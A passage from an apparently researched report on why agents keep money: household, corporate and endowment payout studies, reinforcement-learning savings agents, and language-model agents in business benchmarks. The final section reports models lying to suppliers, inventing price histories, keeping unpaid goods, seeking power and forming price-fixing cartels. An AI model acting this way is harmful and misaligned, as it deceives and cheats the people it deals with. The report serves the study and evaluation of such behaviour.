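| De Nardi and colleagues (2009) | Single retirees | At most 2% |
| Kaji and Manresa | Single retirees | 14–19% |
| De Nardi and colleagues (2021) | Retired couples and singles | 15% |
| Borella and colleagues | Adults from age 26 | 24% |
| Kopczuk and Lupton | Single retirees | About 41% |

The last figure is the share of wealth that people will leave because of the motive, while the others are estimates of how far wealth would fall without it. Even so, three of the five studies used single retirees from the same survey, and their estimates ranged from 2% to 41%. For all households combined, 15% to 25% seems most plausible, because the two studies that include couples, who hold most of the wealth, have estimates in or near that range.

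### Judging an artificial agent by its balance

The identification problem arises whenever an agent could have more than one reason to keep money. An overseer of an artificial agent has better ways to solve it than economists do, because they can change the agent's circumstances and rerun it from the same starting point. For example, the overseer could promise to pay any unexpected bills and see whether the agent still kept a large balance. Households appear to respond to such guarantees. In the 2009 model, cutting the government's guaranteed minimum by a fifth raised the median wealth of the highest-income 90-year-olds from $100,000 to $120,000.

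The household results also suggest that such a test could mislead in two ways. An agent with two reasons to keep money may hardly change its balance when the overseer removes one of them, as happened when De Nardi and colleagues removed medical costs alone. The overseer might then wrongly conclude that the removed reason had never mattered. And an agent that values final wealth as a luxury could spend everything in a test with a small budget, but would keep most of a large one.

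The sizes of the household estimates don't carry over to programs. Retired people save partly because they may live to 95, whereas a program may have a fixed last step or no natural end. People also save for their heirs and their social position, reasons a program lacks unless its reward or instructions supply them.

Retirees' motives are in one respect harder to infer than a program's, because nobody trained retirees on a known reward. A developer who gave an agent no reward for final wealth can at least rule out that it was directly rewarded for holding it. But the economists' method assumes that people follow the best plan for their preferences, and a partly trained agent may not. It might keep money because it never learned when to spend it, and an economist using a model like Lockwood's would then mistake this failure for a bequest motive.

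## What organisations do when pay or rules favour payouts

Economists rarely see a household's reasons for keeping money change while the rest of its life stays the same. Organisations offer a closer test, because pay contracts, taxes and laws sometimes change what decision-makers gain by paying money out. Most of these changes affected only one form of payout, so an increase in that form could be a switch from another form rather than an increase in total payouts.

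### How stock options discourage dividends

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a company share at a price fixed in advance. The executive gains if the share price rises above the fixed price, but usually gets no dividends before buying the share. A dividend takes money out of the company, so the share price falls by about the amount of the dividend.

Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $110 each, and the total of $11,000 includes $500 of spare cash. An executive has an option to buy one share for $100. The company can keep the cash, pay a dividend of $5 per share, or spend the cash on a buyback, in which it purchases some of its own shares. Ignoring taxes, the results are:

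| Use of the $500 | Share price afterwards | Shareholder's total per share | Executive's gain from the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | $110 | $110 | $10 |
| Pay a dividend | $105 | $110 | $5 |
| Buy back shares | $110 | $110 | $10 |

The dividend halves the executive's gain and costs the shareholders nothing. After a buyback the company is worth $500 less but has fewer shares, so the share price stays the same. The option therefore penalises only dividends, and gives the executive no reason to prefer a buyback to keeping the cash.

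Fenn and Liang (1999), in *Corporate Payout Policy and Managerial Stock Incentives*, calculate how much an executive with ten-year options gains from a dividend cut. If a company permanently lowers its yearly dividend from 2.5% to 2% of its share price, it keeps an extra 5% of the price over ten years. The value of a typical new option rises by about half as much as the share price, so the executive gains about 2.5% of the price, or $250,000 on options over $10 million of shares.

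Companies could remove the penalty by lowering the fixed price whenever they pay a dividend. Fenn and Liang report that only 2 of 799 companies that granted options in 1994 protected them from dividends. They think so few did mainly because an accounting rule would have required companies to record protected options as an expense.

### Evidence from companies that use options

*Executive Stock Option Plans and Corporate Dividend Policy* (Lambert, Lanen and Larcker, 1989) studied companies that gave senior executives stock options for the first time. They then paid lower dividends than the researchers would otherwise have expected. But companies choose when to introduce options, and one that foresees a run of good investments may introduce options and hold back dividends for the same reason.

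Fenn and Liang compared 1,108 American companies, averaging each one's payouts over three to five years between 1993 and 1997. Executives' options covered 2.3% of a company's shares on average. Where they covered 2.4 percentage points more (one standard deviation), dividends were lower by 0.38% of the company's market value, almost a third of the average dividend. Buybacks were higher by 0.13% of market value and replaced part of the missing dividends, so total payouts were lower by only 0.13% of market value, about 5% of the average total payout. The figures for dividends, buybacks and total payouts come from separate estimates, so they don't add up exactly.

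Differences in maturity between companies could also produce this pattern. Young, growing companies often pay executives in options to save cash, and they pay few dividends because they have better uses for the money. Fenn and Liang adjusted for growth prospects and found a similar gap, of 0.41%, among 185 companies with plenty of cash and few opportunities to invest it. Jolls, in *Stock Repurchases and Incentive Compensation*, compares options with restricted stock, which executives can't sell for some time but which does earn dividends. Companies that relied heavily on options were more likely to buy back shares, while those that relied on restricted stock were not. This suggests that the treatment of dividends matters, not just the use of shares as pay.

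Some companies have tied executives' bonuses to dividends, which is the nearest equivalent to rewarding an artificial agent for payouts. Fenn and Liang summarise a 1996 study by Lourdes Ferreira White, which found that these companies paid higher dividends. Such bonuses were more common where executives owned little stock, so boards seem to have added them where the incentive to pay dividends was otherwise weak. But a board that wanted higher dividends could also have pressed for them in other ways, so the bonuses may not explain the whole difference.

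### When companies cut back on options

In 2005, a new American accounting rule made companies report the full value of options as an expense, and many then granted fewer of them. *The Effect of Option-based Compensation on Payout Policy*, by Ferri and Li, uses this change to test whether options cause lower dividends. The rule applied to every company at once, so they compared companies it affected strongly with companies it hardly affected. Options fell from 50.7% to 32.5% of executive pay in the quarter of companies with the largest option costs, and from 20.1% to 16.7% in the quarter with the smallest.

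If options hold dividends down, dividends should have risen more at the companies that cut options most. Ferri and Li found no such rise by 2007, and no fall in buybacks. They argue that boards and investors watch dividends too closely for executives to set them for personal gain, and that boards can make up for lost option value with other pay. They also cite a survey in which only 10.6% of executives agreed that unprotected options might lead managers to favour buybacks.

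This result weakens the case for a large effect, but the study may have ended too soon to detect one, because executives still held options from earlier years and companies change their dividends slowly. Ferri and Li also mention a 2014 study by Shue and Townsend, which used the predictable timing of option grants and found that dividends grew more slowly in the first year of each new grant cycle. Options probably influence the form of payouts somewhat, but there is little evidence that they lead companies to keep much more money.

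### The 2003 dividend tax cut

In 2003 the United States cut the top tax rate on dividends from 38.6% to 15%. For an executive in the top bracket, this raised the after-tax value of a one-dollar dividend by 38%, from 61.4 cents to 85 cents. President Bush proposed the surprise cut in January and Congress passed it in May, so executives could not have arranged their 2002 shareholdings with it in mind. Higher dividends would benefit executives who owned shares, but still not those who held only options.

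In *Executive Financial Incentives and Payout Policy*, Brown, Liang and Weisbenner (2004) followed about 1,700 companies a year from 1993 to 2003. The proportion that raised dividends rose from 22.0% in 2002 to 28.7% in 2003. Among companies that had not been paying dividends, the proportion that started rose from 1.2% to 5.9%.

In the decade before the tax cut, executives' shareholdings had no clear relation to dividend increases. In 2003, companies with executive ownership one standard deviation higher were 4.2 percentage points more likely to raise dividends. Among companies that had not been paying dividends, the link appeared only after the law passed. The researchers estimate that executive shareholdings explain about a quarter of the unexpected dividend increases after the cut and about half of the unexpected first dividends. Companies whose executives held more options were still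 less likely to raise dividends, and this relation did not clearly change, as expected if the tax cut made no difference to option holders.

*Dividend Taxes and Corporate Behavior* (Chetty and Saez, 2004) also found the strongest response where executives owned many shares and few options. The response was also strong at companies with large taxable institutional owners or with independent directors who held many shares, so the wishes of other powerful shareholders mattered as well as those of executives.

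This design isolates the incentive better than the option studies do. Companies whose executives own large stakes may differ from others in many ways, such as having a founder in charge. But most of those differences existed before 2003, and shareholdings did not predict dividend increases then. Some other event in 2003 could have affected these companies in particular, but the timing of the first dividends makes this less likely.

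The studies disagree about whether companies paid out more in total. Chetty and Saez conclude that they did. *How Did the 2003 Dividend Tax Cut Affect Stock Prices* (Amromin, Harrison and colleagues, 2005) found a weaker effect on total payouts than on dividends, because many companies scaled back buybacks. Brown and colleagues found that about a third of the companies that started dividends in 2003 cut buybacks so much that their total payouts fell, compared with about 10% in earlier years. Companies whose executives held many shares were also no more likely than others to raise total payouts.

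The switch from buybacks to dividends may have cost other shareholders money, because buybacks were probably still taxed less. Similarly, if a developer rewards only some of an artificial agent's payouts, the agent could make more of those and fewer of the others.

### Universities that cut payouts after losses

A university endowment is an investment fund that supports the university's work. *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Brown, Dimmock and colleagues, 2010) reports that university presidents usually have a strong influence over payouts and that their pay tends to rise with the size of the fund. A president may therefore have a personal reason to protect the balance, much like an agent rewarded partly for final wealth.

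Most endowments follow their own payout rule. A typical rule pays 5% of the fund's average value over three years, so a fund worth $80 million, $90 million and $100 million at the start of those years pays $4.5 million. The rule uses only past values, so a loss during the current year should not affect this year's payout.

Brown and colleagues studied about 200 American doctoral universities, using payout data from 1993 to 2009. They compared each university with others of the same type, public or private, in the same state and year. When an endowment lost an amount equal to 10% of the university's yearly budget, the university cut its payout rate that year by 0.17 to 0.19 percentage points relative to similar universities. Gains of the same size had almost no effect. Among 69 universities with known payout rules, a loss of this size lowered payouts by about half a percentage point relative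 to the rule.

The response came almost entirely from universities whose endowment was within 10% of its value when the current president took office. At these universities, the same loss lowered the payout rate by 0.46 points, while it had no clear effect at the others. Ordinary caution doesn't easily explain this difference, because the size of the endowment on a president's first day has little to do with what the university needs now.

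The results barely changed after adjusting for legal limits on spending, which could have forced some of the cuts. For much of the period, the law restricted spending from gifts that had fallen below their original value. The endowments also did not seem to serve as reserves for hard times, as payouts did not consistently rise when government funding fell.

The sums were modest. At a university that spends $100 million a year and has a $100 million endowment, a $10 million loss would lower that year's payout by about $190,000, from an average of $5.2 million. The payout would fall by $460,000 if the endowment was close to its value when the president took office.

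After a loss of this relative size, universities cut tenured and tenure-track faculty by 2.9% that year and another 6.1% the next. They also cut support staff by 6.5%, but the number of administrators did not clearly change. These cuts look too large for the missing payouts alone to explain, so wider worries about money probably contributed. Still, the people who influenced the payouts seem to have protected both the fund and the administration.

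*The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts* (Rosen and Sappington, 2016) disputes the evidence for hoarding. Brown and colleagues treat every positive investment return as a positive shock, so a fund with a guaranteed return of 3% would have one every year. Most of their negative shocks come from the crashes of 2001–2002 and 2008–2009. Rosen and Sappington instead forecast each endowment's value from its previous two values and treat the forecasting error as the shock.

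A study of more than 700 universities found no clear response to good or bad surprises in the same year. In the following year, a 10% surprise, good or bad, changed payouts by about 13% in the same direction. Applying the earlier study's measure to the same data again showed no statistically clear difference between gains and losses.

However, their estimates are imprecise. A three-year average should pass on only about a third of a surprise in the first year, which would change payouts by about 3%. The margin of error around their 13% estimate runs from below 1% to about 26%, so they could have missed a difference between gains and losses. They also did not test whether payouts depended on the fund's value when the president took office. Hoarding by some university leaders remains plausible, but the evidence rests mainly on one study.

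### The 5% rule for foundations

US law requires private foundations, but not universities, to pay out a minimum amount each year. Before 1969, as Rosen and Sappington explain, the law could require payouts only if a foundation's fund became "unreasonable" in size, which the courts had to decide. A 1969 law set a minimum of 6% of assets a year. Since 1981 the minimum has been 5% of net investment assets, whatever the foundation earns.

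The rule slows accumulation but doesn't prevent it. If a foundation earns 7% a year and pays out 5%, its fund grows by about 2% a year and is 2.7 times as large after 50 years. With the old minimum of 6%, the fund would grow to 1.6 times its starting size.

Foundations that pay out exactly 5%, the legal minimum, may be keeping their funds as large as the law allows, or they may have chosen that figure because it is customary or a rough estimate of what a permanent fund can afford. The universities in Rosen and Sappington's data also pay 5% more often than any other rate, though no law requires them to pay anything. The change in 1981 offers a better test, because foundations that had paid 6% only because they had to should have moved towards 5% afterwards. At least some foundations seem to pay more than they must, since *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* found that spending rates fell after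 a donor's death, and a foundation already at the minimum would have had little room to cut.

The rule applies only to foundations that mainly give money away. Those that provide services themselves are exempt because they have staff to pay and other obligations to meet, and universities have no minimum for the same reason. A practical drawback of this exemption is that an organisation that spends money on its own staff and buildings keeps more control over it than one that makes grants.

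## Reinforcement-learning agents that learn to save and spend

Researchers can often calculate exactly how much a small reinforcement-learning agent should have spent, whereas nobody can calculate exactly what an executive or a university president should have paid out. The researchers write the agent's reward themselves, and in a simple environment they can work out the best policy and measure how far the trained agent falls short of it.

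Economists ran most of these experiments because they wanted a more realistic model of a household than one that assumes perfect planning. They rewarded spending, as is standard in economic theory, and none of them set out to prevent hoarding. Their results are still relevant to whether training with such a reward produces an agent that spends well.

### Learning without any prior knowledge

Shi (2022), in *Learning from zero*, trained an agent to run a simple economy. In each period the agent consumes a share of its goods and invests the rest. Production uses up the investment and yields the next period's goods. The amount depends on the investment and a random shock. The reward is the logarithm of consumption, and the discount factor is 0.99. At the start, the agent knows neither the reward formula nor how investment turns into goods.

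The best policy can be calculated exactly. Suppose the agent invests a share x of its goods. Output is proportional to investment raised to the power 0.4, so investing 1% more yields about 0.4% more goods in the next period, 0.16% more in the period after, and so on. With discounting, these gains add up to 0.396 + 0.396² + …, or about 0.656. The agent therefore does best by maximising ln(1 − x) + 0.656 × ln(x), which gives x = 39.6%. It should consume the other 60.4% in every period, however much it has.

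Shi based the learning method on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains two neural networks. The actor network chooses the share to consume, and the critic network predicts the total reward that will follow. The program keeps adjusting the critic to fit what happened and the actor to make choices for which the critic predicts a high total reward. It also adds random noise to the actor's choices so that the agent explores new ones.

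Shi compared three agents that differed only in how much they explored. The agent with a medium amount of exploration noise learned fastest and came close to the best policy. The other two ended further from it.

Shi then permanently changed the random process so that good periods tended to follow each other. The agent that explored least now consumed almost everything, the agent that explored most invested almost everything, and the agent that explored a medium amount fell in between. But the best policy was still to invest 39.6%, because a shock multiplies the goods available and so adds the same amount to the logarithm however the agent divides them. Both extremes were therefore learning errors. An overseer who saw only the balances might have concluded that the agents had opposite goals, although they had the same reward.

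### Matching the textbook solution

In *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga (2025) obtained more precise results in a standard business-cycle model. A household earns wages and a return on its capital. At each step it chooses how much to work and what fraction of its wealth to consume, and the rest becomes its capital for the next step. Its reward is the logarithm of consumption plus a term for leisure.

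In the simplest version, capital wears out completely after one step, and the best policy is to consume about 66% of wealth. A single household trained with DDPG came close to this after about 10,000 steps and stayed there. In a second version, only 2.5% of capital wears out per step. Wealth then includes capital that will keep producing for many steps, so the best policy is to consume much less of it, about 16% per step if there are no shocks. This version has no exact solution, so the researchers compared the household's choices with those computed by Dynare, a program that economists use to solve such models. The two matched after 10,000 to 100,000 training steps.

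In another experiment, 20 identical households trained together in a setting where workers sometimes lose their jobs and all their wages. Before training, each household held between 0 and 1.2 units of capital, roughly what it would hold if it consumed half its wealth at every step. After training, the households held about 25 units on average. The reward contained no term for capital, but they learned to accumulate it because it let them consume more later.

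In another version, some households earned nothing on their capital and others earned 20% more than the normal return. The first group learned to consume almost all their wealth at every step, while the second consumed very little and grew rich. All the households were rewarded in the same way, so the difference came from what they could earn by saving. A household that can lose all its wages should still keep some savings, and Gabriele and colleagues did not test whether the first group kept enough.

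The DDPG algorithm worked well for one household but learned unreliably with hundreds. Soft actor-critic, a related method that encourages the agent to vary its choices during training, still worked with 529 households.

### How long learning takes

These agents need far more experience than any person could have. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model*, Chen, Joseph and colleagues (2023) trained a household for 2.5 million steps in most of their experiments. Each step represents a quarter of a year, so the training covered 625,000 simulated years. Even so, training can be quick. Gabriele and colleagues trained their largest model for roughly 50 million steps in about two hours on one ordinary processor.

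The number of steps therefore matters little while a simulator is available. It would matter a great deal if an agent had to learn from real payouts, since a grant fund might make only a few hundred a year. An agent managing such a fund would have to learn about spending mostly in simulation, so its behaviour would depend on how closely the simulation resembled the real fund.

### Agents that never learn to spend

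*An Economy of Neural Networks* (Kuriksha, 2021) studies agents that have only a human lifetime in which to learn. Each agent earns an uncertain income and can save but not borrow. The reward has a relative risk aversion (R) of 2, savings earn 3.29% a year, and the discount rate is about 4.2%. Because the return is below the discount rate, the best policy involves only precautionary saving.

The learning rule resembles reinforcement learning but gives the agent more information, including its own reward formula. Several times a year, the agent reviews some remembered years, checks whether saving a little more or less would have raised its reward over that year and the next, and adjusts its network slightly in that direction. A parent with the best policy makes the decisions for the first 20 years while the agent learns from the results. The agent then makes its own decisions for the next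 80 years.

Many agents learned sensible policies, but some fell into one of two traps. In the first, the agent saves nothing. Its network outputs a negative amount of savings, which the rules don't allow, so the program changes it to zero. Small changes to the network then have no effect on what the agent does, so it gets no signal about which changes would help and can stay without savings for the rest of its life.

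In the second trap the agent saves more and more. Its large interest income lets it consume a lot, so an extra unit of consumption is worth little to it. With R = 2, an agent that consumes four times as much as another values an extra unit only a sixteenth as much, and the signal that corrects its mistakes is also a sixteenth as strong. Some agents would have accumulated wealth exponentially if Kuriksha had not capped savings at about twice the most that any agent with the best policy held. These agents kept saving even though nothing in the reward favoured holding wealth.

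A related error can reinforce itself. To decide how much to save this year, the agent must estimate how much it will save next year. If that estimate is too high, next year's consumption looks too low, and the agent saves more now to make up for it. The higher saving then raises the next estimate. Kuriksha reduced this problem with a common technique, basing the estimate on an older, slowly changing copy of the agent's network.

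Kuriksha compared a weaker group of learners with a stronger one that had larger networks, longer memories and more learning steps per year:

| | Weaker learners | Stronger learners | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra consumption needed to make up for mistakes | 13.6% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Share with savings below two months' wages | 15.7% | 7.2% | 2.6% |
| Average share of a small windfall consumed at once | 17% | 11% | 8% |

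On average, the agents held more wealth than they would have under the best policy. But more of them than expected had almost nothing, so the average hides errors in both directions.

Agents made larger mistakes at levels of wealth they had not experienced. Those from poor families, who had learned from years with little money, made bad decisions when they became rich and were more likely than others to end up with extreme wealth. Those from rich families were more likely to end up with no savings. An agent trained on small sums could similarly hoard a large one because it had never learned what to do with so much money.

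Kuriksha also partly remedied this by mixing randomly generated situations, covering a wide range of wealth, into the agent's memories. The larger the share of such situations, the fewer agents fell into traps. Similarly, training for a payout agent could vary its starting balance widely, well beyond the sums it is likely to manage.

### Drifting away from a good policy

An agent that starts with the best policy can also lose it if it keeps learning. In *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (2026), Kaplowitz first trained a neural network to estimate the future reward that each level of savings would bring under the best policy. The simulated consumers then updated these estimates once per quarter from their own experience. They earned a wage when employed and a little under half as much when unemployed, and their reward was the logarithm of consumption.

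After 50 quarters, the consumers spent more on average than they would have under the best policy. Their employment histories also affected their spending. In a separate test with two consumers, one worked for four quarters in a row and then spent too much at every level of savings, while the other was unemployed for four quarters and then spent too little when its savings were low.

Kaplowitz traces this pattern to how the network learns. When a consumer loses its job, its prospects turn out worse than the network predicted, so the program lowers the prediction. The correction is largest near the consumer's current savings and smaller at higher levels. The predicted reward therefore rises more steeply from the current level to the higher ones, which makes extra savings look more valuable than they are, so the consumer spends less. An agent that manages a fund could become too cautious in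 the same way after a run of unexpected bills, even if its reward never changed.

The same correction also makes the value of extra savings fall faster as savings grow, so the consumer spends more of any windfall. Kaplowitz gave unemployed consumers a transfer worth about 78% of a quarter's wage. Those who had started with below-average savings spent 50% of it, and the others spent 34%. These figures are close to the estimates of 53% and 29% for American households during the COVID-19 recession. An agent can therefore combine low spending with a high marginal propensity to consume, so an overseer cannot reliably test for hoarding by giving an agent extra money and watching whether it spends it.

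In one long run, most of the systematic error disappeared after 240 quarters (60 years), although smaller irregular errors remained. This is weak evidence that the drift corrects itself, because it comes from a single run. A developer could avoid the drift by stopping the agent's learning before deployment, but the agent could not then adapt if its costs changed.

These errors have no consistent direction. Kuriksha's agents saved too much on average and Kaplowitz's spent too much, while Shi's did either, depending on how much they explored. Agents rewarded for spending can evidently still learn to save too much.

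Researchers could identify these errors because they knew the best policy. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that reinforcement-learning algorithms can settle on a poor policy without any sign of it, and that small details of the program can determine whether they work at all. For a realistic fund or business, developers would usually have no exact solution to compare with, but they could train several copies of an agent from different random starts and check whether the copies held similar balances. A wide spread like that among Kuriksha's agents would show that training was unreliable, though agreement wouldn't prove that the policy was good.

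### When the reward also pays for holdings

The household trained by Chen and colleagues earns reward for consumption and for the money it holds, and loses reward for hours worked. Economists often include money this way because ready cash makes purchases easier. The household can also hold government bonds, which, unlike money, pay interest.

Under the formula for the best policy, a household that gets no reward for holding money should hold none and keep its savings in bonds. With the weight that Chen and colleagues gave this reward, and inflation of about 4% a year, it should hold money worth about 1.7 quarters of output. The holding rises with the cube root of the weight, so doubling the holding would take a weight eight times as large. A small reward for holding money can therefore produce a substantial balance, and if a developer later reduced the weight without removing it, the balance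 would fall much less than expected.

Chen and colleagues tested the household in four economies with different government policies. In the two with higher inflation, its money holdings came within 0.1% of the best level on average. In the two with lower inflation, it held about 7% and 12% too little, but its reward was still within 0.35% of the best. The reward changes very little with the amount of money in these economies, so training gave the household little incentive to correct the error. An agent trained on a payout reward could likewise score almost perfectly while keeping a balance well away from the best one.

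*The AI Economist* (Zheng and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to a reward for holdings alone. Its simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn coins. A worker's score rises with the coins it holds, though with diminishing returns, and falls with the labour it has done. The reward at each step is the change in this score, so rewards add up over an episode much as step-by-step profits do. The workers learn to specialise: those who earn most from building buy materials, and the others gather and sell them. They part with coins only in trade or taxes. Because labour lowers their score, they have a reason to stop earning at some point, but they have no reason to spend coins on their own enjoyment, since that would not raise their score.

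### Training one agent under both rewards

None of these experiments trained the same agent once with a reward for spending and once with a reward for final wealth. Comparing Gabriele and colleagues' households with the workers in *The AI Economist* can't replace such a test, because the two environments differ in almost everything else. The households also had no choice between safe and risky investments, so the experiments test Merton's prediction about spending but not his prediction about risk.

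The test would be easy to run in Gabriele and colleagues' single-household model. A researcher would keep the environment, the algorithm and the hours of work fixed, and replace the reward for consumption with the logarithm of capital at the end of a 500-step episode. The program requires the household to consume at least 1% of its wealth at each step. In theory, the household would consume exactly that minimum, and its capital would settle at about 17 times the level it reaches when rewarded for consumption.

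Its consumption would differ much less. The larger stock of capital would produce almost three times as much output, so by spending 1% of its wealth the household would consume about 90% as much as it would under the other reward. Most of the remaining output would replace worn-out capital. An overseer who looked only at the amount spent could therefore miss a very large difference in accumulation that would be obvious from spending as a share of wealth.

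Such an experiment would also show whether the two rewards lead to different mistakes. An agent rewarded for final wealth only has to learn never to spend, but the best policy for spending depends on returns, risks and the time remaining, which gives training more chances to go wrong. If that is right, a reward for final wealth should produce hoarding more reliably than a reward for spending produces good spending.

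### What a built-in way to spend leaves out

In all the experiments that reward consumption, the environment defines consumption. The agent chooses an amount, that amount disappears from its wealth, and the agent receives a reward. The experiments therefore test learning under a reward without the loopholes that the developer of a payout agent would have to close, such as self-payment.

Gabriele and colleagues' households must consume between 1% and 99% of their wealth, and Kuriksha's agents have a minimum level of consumption as well as the cap on savings. These limits help the programs run properly, but they also prevent any agent from refusing to spend altogether.

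The agents also had few ways to get more money, since they could only work, save and collect the going return. Households in the larger models competed only through their effect on wages and returns. They could not rob or deceive each other or change the rules, so the absence of such behaviour is no evidence that a reward for spending prevents it.

These networks were also trained from scratch on a single task, and some of Kuriksha's had only eight internal units. A language model has already learned a great deal about money, companies and accounting. This may help it avoid simple failures such as never learning to spend, but it could also find ways of obtaining or keeping money that its developers had not considered.

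## Language-model agents in simulated businesses and towns

Researchers can put a language model in charge of a simulated business without training it first, because they can state its goal in a prompt. In most of these tests, the goal is a high balance or profit at the end. A few studies look at what language models do with money, or advise people to do with it, when nobody scores the model on wealth. If models hold on to money in those studies too, the stated goal can't be the whole explanation.

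### How the business tests keep score

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, released Vending-Bench in February 2025. It gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders goods by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. In this original version, Backlund and Petersson counted unsold goods at wholesale price, so buying stock did not lower the score.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that it also adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Goods left in the machine on the last day now add nothing to the score, so a good agent lets its stock run down as the year ends.

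Other benchmarks differ mainly in how they value what the agent holds besides cash. *AutoVend* puts an agent in charge of 20 vending machines that share a warehouse, and counts unexpired stock at cost. CEO-Bench, by Chen and colleagues, counts cash alone and ends a run in bankruptcy if cash falls below zero. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) places eight companies in one market and scores each on its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus the company's starting value.

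Under all these scores, money that permanently leaves the business is a loss. If an agent earned $15,000 in Vending-Bench 2 and passed it all on to the machine's owner, it would finish with about $500 and rank far below an agent that kept the money. As in Merton's solution for final wealth, the agent should therefore pay out nothing and spend only on things that will bring in more cash.

### The latest scores

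The best results so far are as follows. The CEO-Bench figure is the best of three runs, and the other model results are averages.

| Benchmark | Start and length | Best model | Simple fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | $500, 365 days | GPT-6 Astra, $15,515 | not reported |
| CEO-Bench | $1 million, 500 days | Claude Fable 5, $12.6 million | $15.8 million |
| CEO Arena | $500,000 in cash, 500 days | GPT-6 Astra, gain of $117,000 | loss of $47,000 |
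| AutoVend | 40,000 yuan, 180 days | GPT-6.1 Sol, 309,000 yuan | 211,000 yuan |

Scores on Vending-Bench 2 have risen quickly. In February 2026, the news site Futurism reported an average of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. By late September, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, second only to GPT-6 Astra. Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than its predecessor Opus 5 at $11,182. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times the best model's result.

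Many models did badly even though the prompt asked them to make money. In CEO-Bench, 13 of 16 models finished below their starting cash even in their best run, and in CEO Arena, five of eight lost money on average. All five models in AutoVend made a profit, but four earned less than the fixed rules did. So a low final balance is poor evidence that an agent isn't trying to accumulate wealth.

### Spending cash to finish with more

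A business has to spend cash to invest, so an agent pursuing a high final balance can look like a heavy spender for weeks.

In CEO-Bench, the agent runs a software company that starts with $1 million and no customers. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 let its cash fall to about $626,000 by day 30 while it paid for advertising, product development, computing capacity and operations, and it finished with $12.6 million. It spent 88% of its development budget on improvements for particular groups of customers, which simulated competitors take longer to match than general improvements.

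Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, soon began cutting spending, waiting and protecting its cash. Its best run ended with $70,620, 93% less than it started with. Its income did not cover its running costs, and spending less did not help it find new customers. Chen and colleagues call cash preservation an "unreliable proxy for success" in this simulation because investments often take a long time to pay off.

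The fixed rules that beat every model also required heavy spending, with $6,750 a day going to development and advertising for a single customer group. This spending would have stopped only if cash had fallen to $100,000. Chen and colleagues chose these rules after trying 24 versions in the same simulated world, an advantage the models didn't have. Still, the version they chose used the highest of the three spending levels they tried.

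A cash-only score also gives an agent no reason to leave a working business behind, because a company with no customers on day 500 scores as well as a thriving one with the same cash. Claude Opus 4.8 lost all its customers midway through its best run but finished with $2.4 million, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none left by day 420 but finished with $11.3 million. Both ended with more cash than they started with. An agent rewarded only for payouts would have a similar incentive to disregard the business's future, like the shopkeeper in the earlier example who sells the equipment before the last step.

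CEO Arena shows that two agents with the same goal can affect others differently. Yan and colleagues ran each market twice, once with a given model running a company and once with a fixed rule running the same company. GPT-6 Astra earned $116,000 more than the rule, and its seven rivals together did $350,000 better than they did against the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol earned $132,000 more than the rule, but its rivals did $221,000 worse.

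The researchers tentatively suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol drew more customers away from its rivals. The rivals lost more in sales than they saved by spending less, whereas alongside Astra they saved more than they lost. These are averages over only three simulated worlds, and results for particular pairs of companies varied widely. But the two models' balances alone did not indicate the difference.

In AutoVend, poor management can look like hoarding. Claude Sonnet 5.5 often left machines empty while suitable products sat in the warehouse, and on an average day a quarter of its machines had nothing to sell. Each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan, so it may have been trying to save money, but it finished with less than half as much as the fixed rules did. In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times in five weeks, although some of them had stopped selling. It ordered another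 80 units of one such product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. The extra stock could only add storage charges and expiry losses, so the agent was accumulating goods against its own stated goal.

### Price-fixing and deception

A language model running a business can lie to a supplier or agree on prices with a competitor, which Merton's agent can't do. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email each other. Andon Labs has published findings from these games and from the single-player version.

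Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that three earlier Anthropic models had used deception and sought power to win. Claude Opus 4.8 made less money and still joined price cartels, but less often, and Andon Labs found no instance of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the behaviour returned with the next model. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, in a relationship "where I control the supply chain". Against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start price collusion. In other Andon Labs business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

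Press reports describe an Andon Labs test in which Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began to coordinate prices once they learned they would share a busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT two and Kimi one. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

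The three models that Andon Labs tested in September did not collude, but all deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate deliveries from suppliers and wrote this down as a policy.

Refunds are the closest thing to a payout in these games because they take money out of the business and may bring nothing back. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 across six Arena runs. An agent trying to maximize its balance has a reason to refuse refunds unless unhappy customers will buy less later.

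A high score doesn't seem to require collusion, since GPT-6 Sol earned more than Opus 5 without colluding, although it did cheat suppliers. The simulation may also make lying more profitable than it would be in real life. Chen and colleagues point out that language models play the suppliers in Vending-Bench and can reward promises no real business would accept. The counts come from only a few games, so they are better evidence that models will sometimes behave this way than of how often they would in practice.

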